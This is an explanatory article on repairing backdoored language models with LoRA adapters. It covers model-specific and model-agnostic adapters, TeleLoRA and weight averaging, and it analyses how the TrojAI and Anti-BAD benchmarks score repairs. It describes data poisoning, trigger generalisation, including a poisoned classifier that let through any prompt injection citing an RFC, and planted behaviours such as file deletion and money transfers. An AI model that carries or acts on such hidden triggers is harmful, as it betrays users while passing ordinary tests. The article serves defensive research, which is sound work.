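# Removing backdoors from language models with LoRA adapters: model-specific and model-agnostic approaches

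## Backdoors, LoRA adapters and the two ways of training a repair

A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A backdoored language model does what the attacker wanted when the trigger is present, but otherwise answers questions, writes code and passes its tests like any other model. Almost any word, phrase or feature of a text can be a trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find it by chance.

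Discarding a suspect model is safe but often expensive. The alternative is to repair it by training it a little further, so that the trigger loses its effect and the model otherwise behaves as before. LoRA adapters, which are small add-on updates to a model's weights, suit this task because they need far less compute and storage than a new model. It is less obvious where the training examples should come from. They can come from the damaged model's own triggers, if those are known, or from the triggers of other models. Some methods use no trigger examples.

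### Triggers, planted behaviour and attack success rate

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. It defines a Trojan as a backdoor that makes a neural network behave in a specific way when it meets a specific trigger. The report acknowledges that this definition is awkward to apply. If a network keeps getting one kind of input wrong, an outsider cannot easily tell a planted fault from bad training, and false alarms of this sort were a problem throughout the programme's detection work. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker tunes after training to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, can also look just like triggers to an outsider.

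*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would run into it and grow suspicious. Its glossary gives "trojan" as another term for "backdoor pattern", which is slightly confusing because it also defines the backdoor pattern as something in the input and the trojan as the change to the model. Most of the literature uses "Trojan" and "backdoor" as synonyms covering both the input pattern and the change to the model.

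An attacker can choose the trigger and the planted behaviour separately. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor as a pair of trigger and response, and in its experiments on agents (language models that act through software tools) any trigger could go with any response. The triggers included place names, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal tone. The responses included deleting a file and transferring money. Planted behaviour can also be much milder. Some language models in the TrojAI programme answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product.

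The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, or ASR: the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write it as

ASR(π) = E_x [ 1[ π(x ⊕ δ) = a* ] ]

Here π is the model, x an ordinary input, δ the trigger, x ⊕ δ the input with the trigger in it, and a* the planted behaviour. The inner bracket equals 1 when the model does a* and 0 otherwise, so its average over many triggered inputs is the attack success rate (ASR). A model that does a* on 20 of 100 triggered prompts has an ASR of 20%. The same average over inputs without δ is the false triggering rate, which an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs to keep close to zero.

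Even a low ASR leaves a risk, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. If the ASR is 2% and attempts are independent, fifty tries give a 64% chance of at least one success. Zhan and colleagues raise the same concern about one of their own models, which still responded to 2 in 100 triggered inputs after all its further training.

### How a backdoor gets in, and whether it comes out

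Reese and colleagues classify backdoor attacks by what the attacker changes. Data poisoning is the most common type in the research literature. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the planted behaviour, and the model learns to associate the two. An attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly instead. A rarer kind of attack hides the backdoor in standard components of the architecture, such as activation functions.

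Many users would encounter any of these backdoors in a file of weights they download. Someone has tampered with the weights before the download, and the file comes with no reliable record of how it was made. The file can also be a LoRA adapter that the user adds to a trustworthy base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examines this case.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and found that an attack needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. The share of the data an attacker must control therefore shrinks as training sets grow. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make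 large models hard to poison.

Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that their backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger better. Later attempts to reproduce the result on open models have had mixed results, depending on details such as the optimizer used to install the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless software tasks cut ASR from 100% to between 7% and 20% in three models, but that the reinforcement learning that followed removed little of what remained. Reese and colleagues still list complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a defender can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that the model is clean.

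### A trigger that fired on any RFC

The attacker chooses the words of a trigger, but training determines which feature of those words the model responds to. Lelle's study shows how much the trigger the model learns can differ from the one the attacker chose.

Lelle trained an adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open language model, to classify user prompts as harmless or as prompt injections (text that tries to override a language model's instructions). A few per cent of the training examples were poisoned. These were injections that opened with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document, and were labelled harmless. The trained classifier accepted as harmless every injection in the test set that opened with the phrase. On prompts without the phrase, its accuracy stayed at about 95%, much the same as that of an adapter trained without poisoned examples,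 so the usual tests did not reveal the backdoor.

Lelle then tried 42 different opening phrases on the classifier. For the most heavily poisoned adapter, the success rates were these:

| Opening phrase | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The exact training phrase | 1.00 |
| Other RFC numbers and sections | 0.96 |
| An RFC number with no section | 0.90 |
| ISO, NIST, OWASP or CWE citations with a section | 0.17 |
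| A section reference with no authority | 0.05 |
| Random rare phrases | 0.03 |

The model had learned to respond to the token RFC followed by a number, regardless of capitalisation or spacing. This trigger was broader than the exact string but much narrower than technical citations in general. A little of the effect also occurred with citations of other authorities, which scored 0.17, compared with 0.00 on a clean adapter.

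Llama 3.2 1B learned the same phrase differently, responding mainly to the lower-case word "per". Phrases that opened with it triggered the backdoor 90% of the time, whatever came next, and other phrases only 5%. On Qwen, a longer trigger in ordinary English produced a backdoor that still worked after some rewording but depended on capitalisation, and no other category of phrase set it off. The evidence is thin in places, because each column of Lelle's phrase test comes from a single adapter and the Llama comparison uses only four. Still, a gap between 0.96 and 0.17 is hard to attribute to chance.

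A repair that teaches a model to ignore one exact string may still let similar strings trigger the backdoor, unless the repair generalises as broadly as the backdoor did. Knowing the trigger in one model is also only a rough guide to what will activate the backdoor in another, even if the attacker used the same words on both.

### How a LoRA adapter changes a model

Most of a language model consists of large matrices of numbers, its weights. Each matrix W takes in a vector x, the model's internal representation of the text at that point, and returns Wx. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every matrix. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves W frozen and learns a correction in the form of two thin matrices multiplied together:

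W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the correction, and dividing it by r reduces the need to retune the training settings when r changes. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original, with the backdoor still working.

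Each row of A measures how strongly the input points in one direction, and the adapter adds the matching column of B to the output in proportion to that measurement. A rank-16 adapter can detect sixteen independent directions at each matrix and add one response for each. In this picture, the adapter suppresses a backdoor by detecting the directions that the trigger introduces into the input and adding a term to the output that cancels their effect.

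The size of a LoRA adapter for a weight matrix is the adapter's rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output widths (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or one for every 128 in the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file needed for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank 4 on a subset of the matrices. Storing a separate adapter for every damaged model is therefore no great burden, and a defender is more likely to run short of examples to train it on.

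After training, the user can merge the adapter into the model by computing W′ and storing it in place of W. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed. Merging is reversible because a LoRA repair only adds a correction to the damaged weights. Anyone who kept the adapter can subtract it and get W back, including the backdoor.

An adapter's rank limits what it can learn. In Lelle's experiments, with the number of poisoned examples fixed, adapters of rank 8 learned the backdoor only partly, with a mean attack success rate of 53%, while ranks 16 and 32 reached 100%. Accuracy on the ordinary task hardly changed. These adapters were trained to plant a backdoor, and removing one may need a higher or lower rank.

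Which matrices the adapter changes may also matter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which carry information between positions in the text, and froze the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Lelle traced the RFC backdoor to the feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers by replacing internal activations. Intervening on one type of feed-forward matrix cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%, while intervening on the attention layers' value matrices had little effect. An adapter that changes only attention might still be able to stop the trigger's signal before it reaches the feed-forward blocks, but we can't assume that it will.

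### Model-specific and model-agnostic adapters

To train a repair adapter directly, a defender needs repair examples, each pairing a triggered prompt with the clean answer the model should give. Lin, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *TeleLoRA*, call these alignment examples. They attach a trigger to an ordinary question and use the clean model's reply to the question without the trigger as the answer. Training then adjusts A and B until the damaged model gives a similar reply despite the trigger.

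Lin and colleagues compare model-specific and model-agnostic adapters. A model-specific adapter learns only from repair examples for the triggers of the model under repair. A model-agnostic adapter learns from repair examples pooled across many models, which may or may not match the one under repair. Both kinds are trained on the target model while its weights stay frozen, and they differ only in where the repair examples come from. The word "agnostic" therefore describes the data, and the finished adapter still belongs to one model.

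A score for "model-agnostic LoRA" means something different depending on whether the training pool includes examples for the target model's own trigger. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), the pool includes them, so the model-agnostic adapter is trained on all the model-specific adapter's examples plus those from all the other models. In their test on the TrojAI models, the organisers kept the triggers secret, so no matching examples existed and nobody could have trained a model-specific adapter.

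### Three other meanings of "model-agnostic"

Outside this comparison the same word can describe quite different things, and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge the evidence.

The most ambitious meaning is a single adapter file that works on any model. Simple arithmetic rules out much of this. B and A have to fit the dimensions of W, so nobody can add an adapter for a 4096-wide matrix to a 3072-wide one. Between two fine-tuned versions of the same base model the shapes do match and the copy runs without an error. The copied adapter still picks up the directions it learned from the first model, though, and those need not be the ones that carry the second model's backdoor. (LoRA was built for swapping in the other direction, with many adapters taking turns on one frozen base.)

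A procedure can also be model-agnostic, if a defender can follow the same steps on every model without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. Huang and colleagues study a trigger-free method of this sort, in which the defender plants a known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. The defender must still repeat the steps on each model, and each run produces a separate set of changed weights.

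TeleLoRA, the method Lin and colleagues' paper is named after, uses a second network that learns from several models and then predicts the weights of a new adapter for each model it is given. It fits neither description, because all the models share this network but each gets a different adapter.

| Approach | Shared between models | New for each model | Needs examples of the target's trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
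| Model-specific adapter | Training method only | Repair examples and adapter | Yes |
| Model-agnostic adapter, in Lin and colleagues' sense | Pool of repair examples | Adapter | No, though the pool may contain some |
| Copied adapter | The adapter itself | Nothing | No |
| Trigger-free procedure | The steps | The changed weights | No |
| Generated adapter | The generator network | Adapter | No |

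### Two models and two triggers

Suppose two models, P and Q, are fine-tuned from the same base model. The phrase "copper lantern" makes P end its answer with an advertisement, and the phrase "winter ledger" makes Q refuse to answer. A defender has found P's trigger and written a thousand repair examples for it, but nobody has found Q's trigger.

The defender can train a model-specific adapter for P. At the start of training, P answers each "copper lantern" question with an advertisement, while the repair example has a plain answer, so training has a definite error to correct. If training succeeds, the phrase no longer triggers advertisements, but other triggers may remain. P may respond to a wider feature, such as any mention of a lantern, that the examples cover only in part. It may also have a second trigger that nobody has found. Reese and colleagues put as many as four triggers into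 some of their image classifiers.

The defender has no data for training a model-specific adapter for Q, but can train a model-agnostic one on Q with P's examples. However, "copper lantern" has no special effect on Q, which already answers those questions normally. Training therefore has little misbehaviour to correct and mostly teaches Q to imitate the wording of the reference answers. Q's real trigger, "winter ledger", never appears in the examples. The adapter could learn to ignore odd phrases next to a question in general, and that might carry over to "winter ledger", but nothing in the examples forces it to.

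A little algebra shows what the carry-over depends on. Suppose that, at one matrix W in Q, the phrase "winter ledger" adds a vector u of length 1 to the input, and that the resulting push on the output, Wu, sets off the refusal. Take α = r = 1. A rank-one adapter with A = uᵀ and B = −Wu then cancels the push exactly:

W′u = Wu − Wu(uᵀu) = 0

because uᵀu = 1. Any input at right angles to u passes through as before, so the model loses nothing else. This is what a model-specific adapter for Q would aim at, if the defender had the examples for it.

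Now suppose, generously, that P's examples have taught the adapter to cancel v, the direction (also of length 1) that "copper lantern" adds to the input in Q. The adapter has A = vᵀ and B = −Wv, and when "winter ledger" turns up the result is

W′u = Wu − (vᵀu)Wv

The number vᵀu measures how far the two directions overlap. If they are unrelated, it is 0 and the backdoor works as before. If it is 0.3, the adapter subtracts 0.3 times Wv, which may or may not be enough to stop the refusal. A repair for one phrase works for the other only when the model represents the two phrases in nearly the same way. Real backdoors run through many layers with nonlinear steps in between, so no actual adapter will cancel one this exactly, but its effect is likely to still depend on the overlap in some form.

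If somebody later discovers "winter ledger" and adds a thousand examples of it to the pool, the model-agnostic adapter for Q will have the examples it needs, and they will make up half of its training data. With eight models in the pool and equal numbers of examples for each, the useful share falls to an eighth. The other seven-eighths might teach the adapter to resist unfamiliar phrases in general, including phrases similar to "winter ledger" that the defender had not thought to include. They might equally use up training steps and some of the adapter's limited rank on phrases that Q would never have reacted to.

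## How backdoor removal is scored in the TrojAI and Anti-BAD benchmarks

Two public competitions put entrants in roughly the position of model Q's defender, who had a damaged model and did not know its trigger. They are the language-model repair round of the TrojAI programme, which IARPA and NIST opened in October 2024, and the Anti-BAD Challenge, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Both combine how often the backdoor still works and how much ability the model has kept into a single score, but their formulas are very different. Leaving every model unchanged would score only slightly worse than 0.5 on TrojAI, but close to zero on Anti-BAD if the backdoors are strong.

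### The TrojAI repair round

In NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* round, entrants received two models to practise on. Lin and colleagues, who took part, describe them as a clean Gemma-2-2B and a Llama-3.1-8B backdoored with a trigger phrase. Each entry then had to repair 21 hidden models, some of them clean. Lin and colleagues call the hidden models' architectures undisclosed, but the round's web page lists only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, and NIST drew the hidden models from the same distribution as the practice models. Entrants could therefore expect the hidden models to share the practice models' architectures, but not their triggers.

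NIST trained the models on 20,000 instruction prompts from a customised version of OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers. It planted backdoors of three strengths, with an attack success rate (ASR) of about 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 (give or take 10%), and put the trigger at a random place in each prompt.

The planted behaviours were harder to spot than those in the programme's earlier language-model round. Reese and colleagues describe how the trigger and response in that round were both fixed strings, which the models learned too well. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that had learned it would supply the last two words whenever a prompt ended in "mercury". The organisers then kept fixed triggers but had a Llama model write the planted answers, so that a backdoor changed the subject of the reply instead of producing one set sentence. This change led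 to the models that inserted advertisements into correct answers. They produced advertisements that were not in their training data, so a repair can't remove the behaviour by blocking one string of output.

Each team packed its method into a software container, which NIST ran unattended on its own machines, with no internet connection and one hour of computing time per hidden model. NIST withheld its 100 test prompts for each model while the repair was running. Reese and colleagues explain that people who can read a model's inputs and outputs may work out the backdoor themselves, and the programme's goal was automatic methods. A team could use a model-specific adapter only if its container first found the trigger on its own, within the hour.

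The programme also deliberately released fewer practice models as it went on, to push teams towards general methods. An image-classifier repair round in June 2024 had 287 public models and 24 hidden ones. In that round, a method from SRI, the institute where Lin and colleagues work, scored at least 0.94 out of 1. It had learned from 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, and it corrected the model's internal activations as each image came in. No language-model entry in the final report scored close to that. The number of practice models probably explains only part of the gap, because the image triggers were also simpler.

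NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), a public data record, now lists the 21 previously hidden models as available, so a score reported on them today may come from a method tuned on the same models.

### The Fidelity score

The programme's score for a repair is called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (MMLU after / MMLU before)

The first factor is the relative fall in attack success rate. The second is the share of general ability that the model keeps after the repair, which the programme measures with MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four answer choices per question.

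Suppose a repair lowers a poisoned model's ASR from 0.80 to 0.20 and its MMLU score from 0.60 to 0.57. The relative fall in ASR is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and the model keeps 0.57/0.60 = 0.95 of its MMLU score. Its Fidelity is 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71.

Because the score uses the relative fall in ASR, a model whose ASR goes from 0.50 to 0.25 gets the same first factor as one that goes from 0.95 to 0.475, although the second still does what the attacker wants on nearly half of triggered prompts. With 100 test prompts per model, a measured ASR of zero does not rule out a backdoor that still works occasionally. A backdoor that works 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never showing up in 100 independent tries.

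MMLU measures only some of the damage a repair might do. A model could become worse at following instructions or writing code without losing much on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. MMLU also doesn't measure what the owner gained by fine-tuning. Somebody who submitted the public original in place of the suspect model would probably score close to 1, even though all of the fine-tuning would be lost.

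Clean models have no backdoor to remove, so Reese and colleagues set the ASR factor to 1 for them, and their score is just the share of MMLU accuracy they keep. Including clean models is useful because a defender often doesn't know whether a suspect model has a backdoor, and a repair can damage a clean model. But under this rule, an entrant gets a perfect score of 1 on a clean model by leaving it unchanged.

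### What an entrant scores for doing nothing

How much this matters depends on how many of the 21 hidden models were clean. Reese and colleagues don't give the number, but it follows from the leaderboard they reproduce, which shows each entry's average MMLU on the poisoned models, on the clean models and on all of them. For the entry whose averages lie furthest apart, these are 0.53380, 0.50959 and 0.52343. The share of poisoned models is therefore

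(0.52343 − 0.50959) / (0.53380 − 0.50959) = 0.572

and 12 out of 21 is 0.571. The other entries fit the same split. Every ASR on the board is also a whole number of 1,200ths, as it should be with 12 poisoned models and 100 prompts for each.

There were 9 clean models and 12 poisoned ones. An entrant who changed nothing would score 1 on each clean model and 0 on each poisoned one, for an average of 9/21, or 0.43. This average is calculated from the published figures, assuming that the leaderboard shows the plain mean of the 21 Fidelity values. NIST does not publish it as a baseline.

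We can check that assumption against one of the real entries. It cut ASR to 0.405, the lowest on the leaderboard, but its models' MMLU fell to 0.251, which is what guessing would give. If the models started with an ASR of 0.76 and an MMLU of 0.59, a plain mean gives a score of 0.296, close to the published 0.298. Despite its low ASR, the entry scored well below an entrant who did nothing.

The starting values in that check come from an entry called "trojai-example", which has an ASR of 0.761, the highest average MMLU on the leaderboard and a Fidelity of 0.455. Reese and colleagues describe trojai-example as a template that shows teams how to package their code, and don't explain what repair it applies, if any. Judging by its scores, it appears to apply very little. If NIST spread the three planted strengths evenly, the poisoned models started with an average ASR of about 0.75, which trojai-example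 barely changed. Its Fidelity is only 0.03 above the do-nothing score, a difference that could be a slight real effect or measurement noise.

More generally, if a method keeps a share u of every model's MMLU and cuts every backdoor's ASR by a fraction r, its score is

u × (9 + 12r) / 21

The best Fidelity on the leaderboard is 0.52. If the method caused no loss of ability, that score corresponds to r = 0.16, meaning it removed about a sixth of the backdoors' effect. A method that lowers a model's MMLU score by 10% has to cut ASR by a little over 8% to score the same as leaving the model unchanged.

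Guessing gets a quarter of MMLU questions right, so a model completely ruined by a repair still keeps 0.25/0.59, or 0.42, of its measured ability. If it also never performs the planted behaviour, its Fidelity is 0.42 whether it was clean or poisoned. Ruining all 21 models would therefore score almost exactly the same as leaving them untouched. Fidelity figures from this round can't be interpreted reliably without looking at ASR and MMLU separately.

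Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved and note that a repair always reduces accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was already clean. The language-model scores support their caution, although the test was hard. Teams had only one hour of computing and two practice models, and might have done better with more of either. Even with more computing, a good score would not prove that a model is clean, because fidelity covers only the trigger that NIST planted. It does not cover a second trigger or near variants of the first, such as the RFC numbers in Lelle's classifier.

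### The Anti-BAD Challenge

The Anti-BAD (Anti-Backdoor) Challenge was part of IEEE SaTML 2026, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It had two tasks in each of three tracks: text generation in English, classification in English, and classification in more than 35 languages. According to the challenge's *Starter Kit*, entrants received three backdoored models of the same architecture for each task. The *Call for Participation* states that the organisers poisoned each model by a different method and kept the methods secret.

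The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* rules out access to training data, knowledge of the backdoors and clean reference models. Entrants did, however, have clean and poisoned validation examples to practise with during the development phase. The test phase used new models and provided no such examples. Entrants received the test inputs without the correct answers, and submitted predictions on those inputs instead of a repaired model. In TrojAI, participants had to finish repairing the model before it was run on any test prompts.

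The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* allowed 24 hours of computing time on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and called for methods that focus on the models' weights.

The published score for each task is the geometric mean of utility and backdoor mitigation, as a percentage, and the overall score is the plain average over the six tasks. (The task description gives another formula, utility minus ASR, which the leaderboard does not use.) If mitigation means 1 − ASR, then

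Score = 100 × √(utility × (1 − ASR))

A model with a utility of 0.90 and an ASR of 0.20 scores 85. A model with an ASR of 1 scores 0, whatever its utility. The average excludes clean models, which would inflate it.

In February 2026 the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) published test results for nine teams, along with a clean reference and a baseline for comparison. The clean reference is a model trained on data without a backdoor. The baseline only averages the backdoored models' weights.

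| Task | Weight averaging | Clean reference | Winner (AIST_ICT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 91.20 | 87.29 | 90.86 |
| Generation 2 | 92.87 | 89.44 | 92.43 |
| Classification 1 | 75.73 | 88.15 | 95.49 |
| Classification 2 | 75.20 | 91.86 | 95.83 |
| Multilingual 1 | 89.47 | 96.82 | 95.08 |
| Multilingual 2 | 62.44 | 71.14 | 76.21 |
| Overall | 81.15 | 87.45 | 90.98 |

The winning entry scored higher than the clean reference overall. This is possible because the clean reference is an ordinary model that makes mistakes, so an entry with better task accuracy can outscore it. Even plain averaging outscored it on the two generation tasks.

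Averaging, which takes only a few lines of code, also beat the winning method on both generation tasks, by less than half a point each time. These are the Anti-BAD tasks most comparable to TrojAI's, because TrojAI's models also answer in free text. The winner's whole lead came from the other four tasks, mainly English classification, where it was about 20 points ahead.

The results do not show which kind of adapter works better. The top three teams had to submit their code and a report on their methods, but the organisers promised to keep the code private, and the results page lists only team names and scores. It is not known whether any of the three (AIST_ICT, UNIST and ptrcklv, in order of rank) used LoRA adapters.

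### Why three backdoored models are easier to repair than one

Weight averaging comes from Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, a paper whose authors include Qiongkai Xu, one of the challenge's organisers. For n models of the same shape, the merged weights are

W′ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

The method needs no triggers, training or data. To see why it can work, suppose that three models have learned the same task from the same starting point, so that each weight matrix is a shared part S plus a change Dᵢ that carries that model's own backdoor. The average is then

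W′ = S + (D₁ + D₂ + D₃) / 3

Averaging leaves the shared part S unchanged. If the first model's trigger adds a vector u to the input, the backdoor changes that model's output by D₁u. If the other two backdoors don't respond to this trigger, D₂u and D₃u are close to zero, so the merged model's output changes by only about D₁u/3, which may be too little to change the answer. But if all three models had the same backdoor D, the average would be S + D, and the backdoor would keep its full strength, as the task does. The method therefore depends on the backdoors being different, which the Anti-BAD organisers guaranteed.

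Arora and colleagues tested this mainly on BERT, a small language model from 2018, with five kinds of attack. These are their attack success rates, in per cent, for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative:

| Attack and its trigger | No defence | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (rare words) | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 8.6 |
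| InsertSent (an added sentence) | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic (a sentence structure) | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| LWS (substituted synonyms) | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| BITE (words typical of one label) | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 41.4 |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93% throughout. Surprisingly, mixing five backdoored models worked better than mixing one backdoored model with one clean model. The algebra suggests this is because each backdoor keeps half its strength in a mixture of two models but only a fifth in a mixture of five. The experiment changed both the number of models and whether the added models were clean, so it doesn't show that backdoored partners are as good as clean ones.

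The last column also matters for Anti-BAD. BITE has an attack success rate (ASR) of 41% against a clean model, which has no backdoor, because the test counts every triggered review that gets the attacker's label, including ordinary misclassifications. No model can be expected to have an ASR of zero on a classifier backdoor benchmark that counts success this way.

Averaging is less dependable than this table suggests. When the Anti-BAD organisers introduced new models for the test phase, its scores on the two English classification tasks fell from 89.86 and 88.26 in the development phase to about 75. The clean reference lost less than four points on either task. The secret poisoning methods used in the new models were evidently harder to counter by averaging, though the reason is not clear from the published scores.

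Having several models helps in other ways too. If only one of the three reacts to a trigger, the other two will usually agree on a normal answer, so a defender can take a majority vote. The disagreement also marks the input as suspicious. A defender could pair such inputs with the majority's answers and use them to train a model-specific adapter for the model that disagreed, without identifying the trigger. TrojAI entrants had no such set of models to compare with a hidden model. The closest they could come was to average it with a public model of the same architecture.

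### One repair under both formulas

It is tempting to put the winning 90.98 next to TrojAI's best of 0.52 and conclude that the field advanced enormously in a year. The entrants had different information, though, and the formulas give different numbers even for the same repair. Take the poisoned model from the Fidelity example again, with an ASR of 0.80 and a test accuracy of 0.60, and let accuracy stand in for both MMLU and utility:

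| State of the model | ASR | Accuracy | Fidelity | Anti-BAD formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 35 |
| The repair worked through above | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 68 |
| Backdoor halved, no loss of accuracy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60 |
| Backdoor gone, accuracy nearly halved | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 57 |
| Perfect repair | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 77 |

A perfect repair scores 1.00 on Fidelity, which measures ability relative to the backdoored model, and 77 on the Anti-BAD score, which measures ability directly. Rescaling would not reconcile the two scores, because they rank the middle repairs differently. Fidelity gives a higher score to the model without a backdoor, 0.55 to 0.50, while Anti-BAD's geometric mean gives a higher score to the one that kept its accuracy. They disagree because Fidelity divides by the original ASR. If a backdoor originally worked every time,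 both formulas would rank repairs in the same order, but TrojAI planted some backdoors with an ASR of only about 0.5.

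## How TeleLoRA generates an adapter for a model it has not seen

Entrants in the TrojAI repair round had no repair examples for the hidden models they were scored on. Lin and colleagues designed TeleLoRA for this situation and published it in March 2025. They train a small neural network, the generator, on models for which they have repair examples. The generator learns to predict the weights of a LoRA adapter from a model's internal activity on ordinary text. To repair a new model, the defender runs ordinary text through it, records its internal activity and passes that to the generator, which outputs an adapter.

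### From activations to an adapter

A weight matrix W, together with a fixed vector b that some models add to Wx, makes up a linear layer. The numbers in x are activations, one per neuron, and their count H is the layer's width. The procedure treats every linear layer separately:

1. The defender runs N pieces of reference text through the model and records one input vector per text at this layer. Lin and colleagues found that 50 texts were often enough. The vectors form a table X with N rows and H columns.
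2. The generator takes X and outputs two tables of the same size.
3. The defender draws r of the N rows at random to form U and V, which each have r rows and H columns. The number r becomes the adapter's rank, which was 20 in the TrojAI experiment.
4. W(I + VᵀU)x + b replaces Wx + b, where I is the identity matrix.

Multiplying out the brackets shows that this is an ordinary low-rank update:

W(I + VᵀU) = W + (WVᵀ)U

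This is the LoRA formula with A = U, B = WVᵀ and α = r. Its rank is at most r, and the defender can merge it into W as usual. The only real difference is that B must have the form WVᵀ. If W is square and invertible, this doesn't restrict the adapter, because every B can be written in that form. If W maps a narrow input to a wider output, as the first matrices of a feed-forward block do, the adapter can only add outputs that W could already produce from some other input. The benefit of this form is that the generator only has to fit the width of the layer's input, regardless of the output's size.

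A layer with two neurons shows what such an adapter does. Take U = (0, 1) and V = (0, −1). Then

I + VᵀU = [1 0; 0 1] + [0 0; 0 −1] = [1 0; 0 0]

An input of (3, 5) becomes (3, 0) before it reaches W, because U measures the second neuron's activity, 5, and V subtracts that amount from the same neuron. If a trigger acts on this layer only by raising the second neuron's activity, W's output no longer depends on the trigger, but anything useful that the neuron carried is lost too. Setting V = (0, −0.5) would instead halve the second neuron's activity, and V = (1, −1) would move it to the first neuron, giving (8, 0).

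A real trigger is unlikely to be represented by a single neuron, but the formula works for any direction. Setting U = uᵀ and V = −uᵀ removes a direction u of length 1. In the earlier example, a model-specific adapter for "winter ledger" would aim for the same repair. TeleLoRA's adapters can therefore cancel a backdoor at a given layer, but it is difficult to find u without running the trigger phrase through the model.

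### Why the order of the neurons must not matter

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. If they are shuffled and their connecting weights are shuffled to match, the network still computes the same function. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) also uses this property for backdoor defence. Separately trained models have their neurons in unrelated orders, and an attacker can shuffle a model's neurons on purpose. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) found that shuffling hides a backdoor from methods that compare a suspect model's weights with those of the model it came from.

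If the two neurons in the example above are swapped, the input becomes (5, 3), the columns of W change places, and the trigger acts on the first neuron. The correct adapter is then U = (1, 0) and V = (−1, 0), which turns (5, 3) into (0, 3) and gives the same output as before the swap. A generator that still produced U = (0, 1) and V = (0, −1) would set the unaffected neuron to zero and leave the trigger's effect in place.

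In general, if a matrix P reorders the columns of X, the generator f must reorder U and V in the same way, so that f(XP) = f(X)P. Mathematicians call this permutation equivariance. The repaired layer then gives the same result in either order, because PPᵀ = I:

WP(I + PᵀVᵀUP)Pᵀx = W(I + VᵀU)x

The order of the reference texts shouldn't matter either. VᵀU is a sum with one term per row, so reordering the rows of U and V together leaves it unchanged.

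A large ordinary network might learn this rule from many shuffled examples. Lin and colleagues build it in instead, by asking which of a function's coefficients the symmetry forces to be equal. Take a function of three numbers that must not depend on their order. Written as a power series up to squared terms, an unrestricted function has 13 coefficients. The symmetry leaves four:

f(x) = a + b Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) Σxᵢ² + c₁ (Σxᵢ)²

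The formula contains only sums over the inputs, so it also works for four numbers or four thousand, with the same four coefficients.

Hartford, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets*, derived the corresponding layer for tables. Their main example was a table of film ratings, in which the order of the users and the films is arbitrary. Each entry of the output is

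Yₙₘ = σ(w₁Xₙₘ + w₂ · mean of column m + w₃ · mean of row n + w₄ · mean of the whole table + w₅)

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The layer has five learned numbers, whatever the size of the table. An unrestricted layer between two tables of 50 rows and 4,096 columns would need about 42 billion weights, and it would not fit a table of any other size. This is how one TeleLoRA generator can serve models of different widths: a wider model only gives it more entries to average over.

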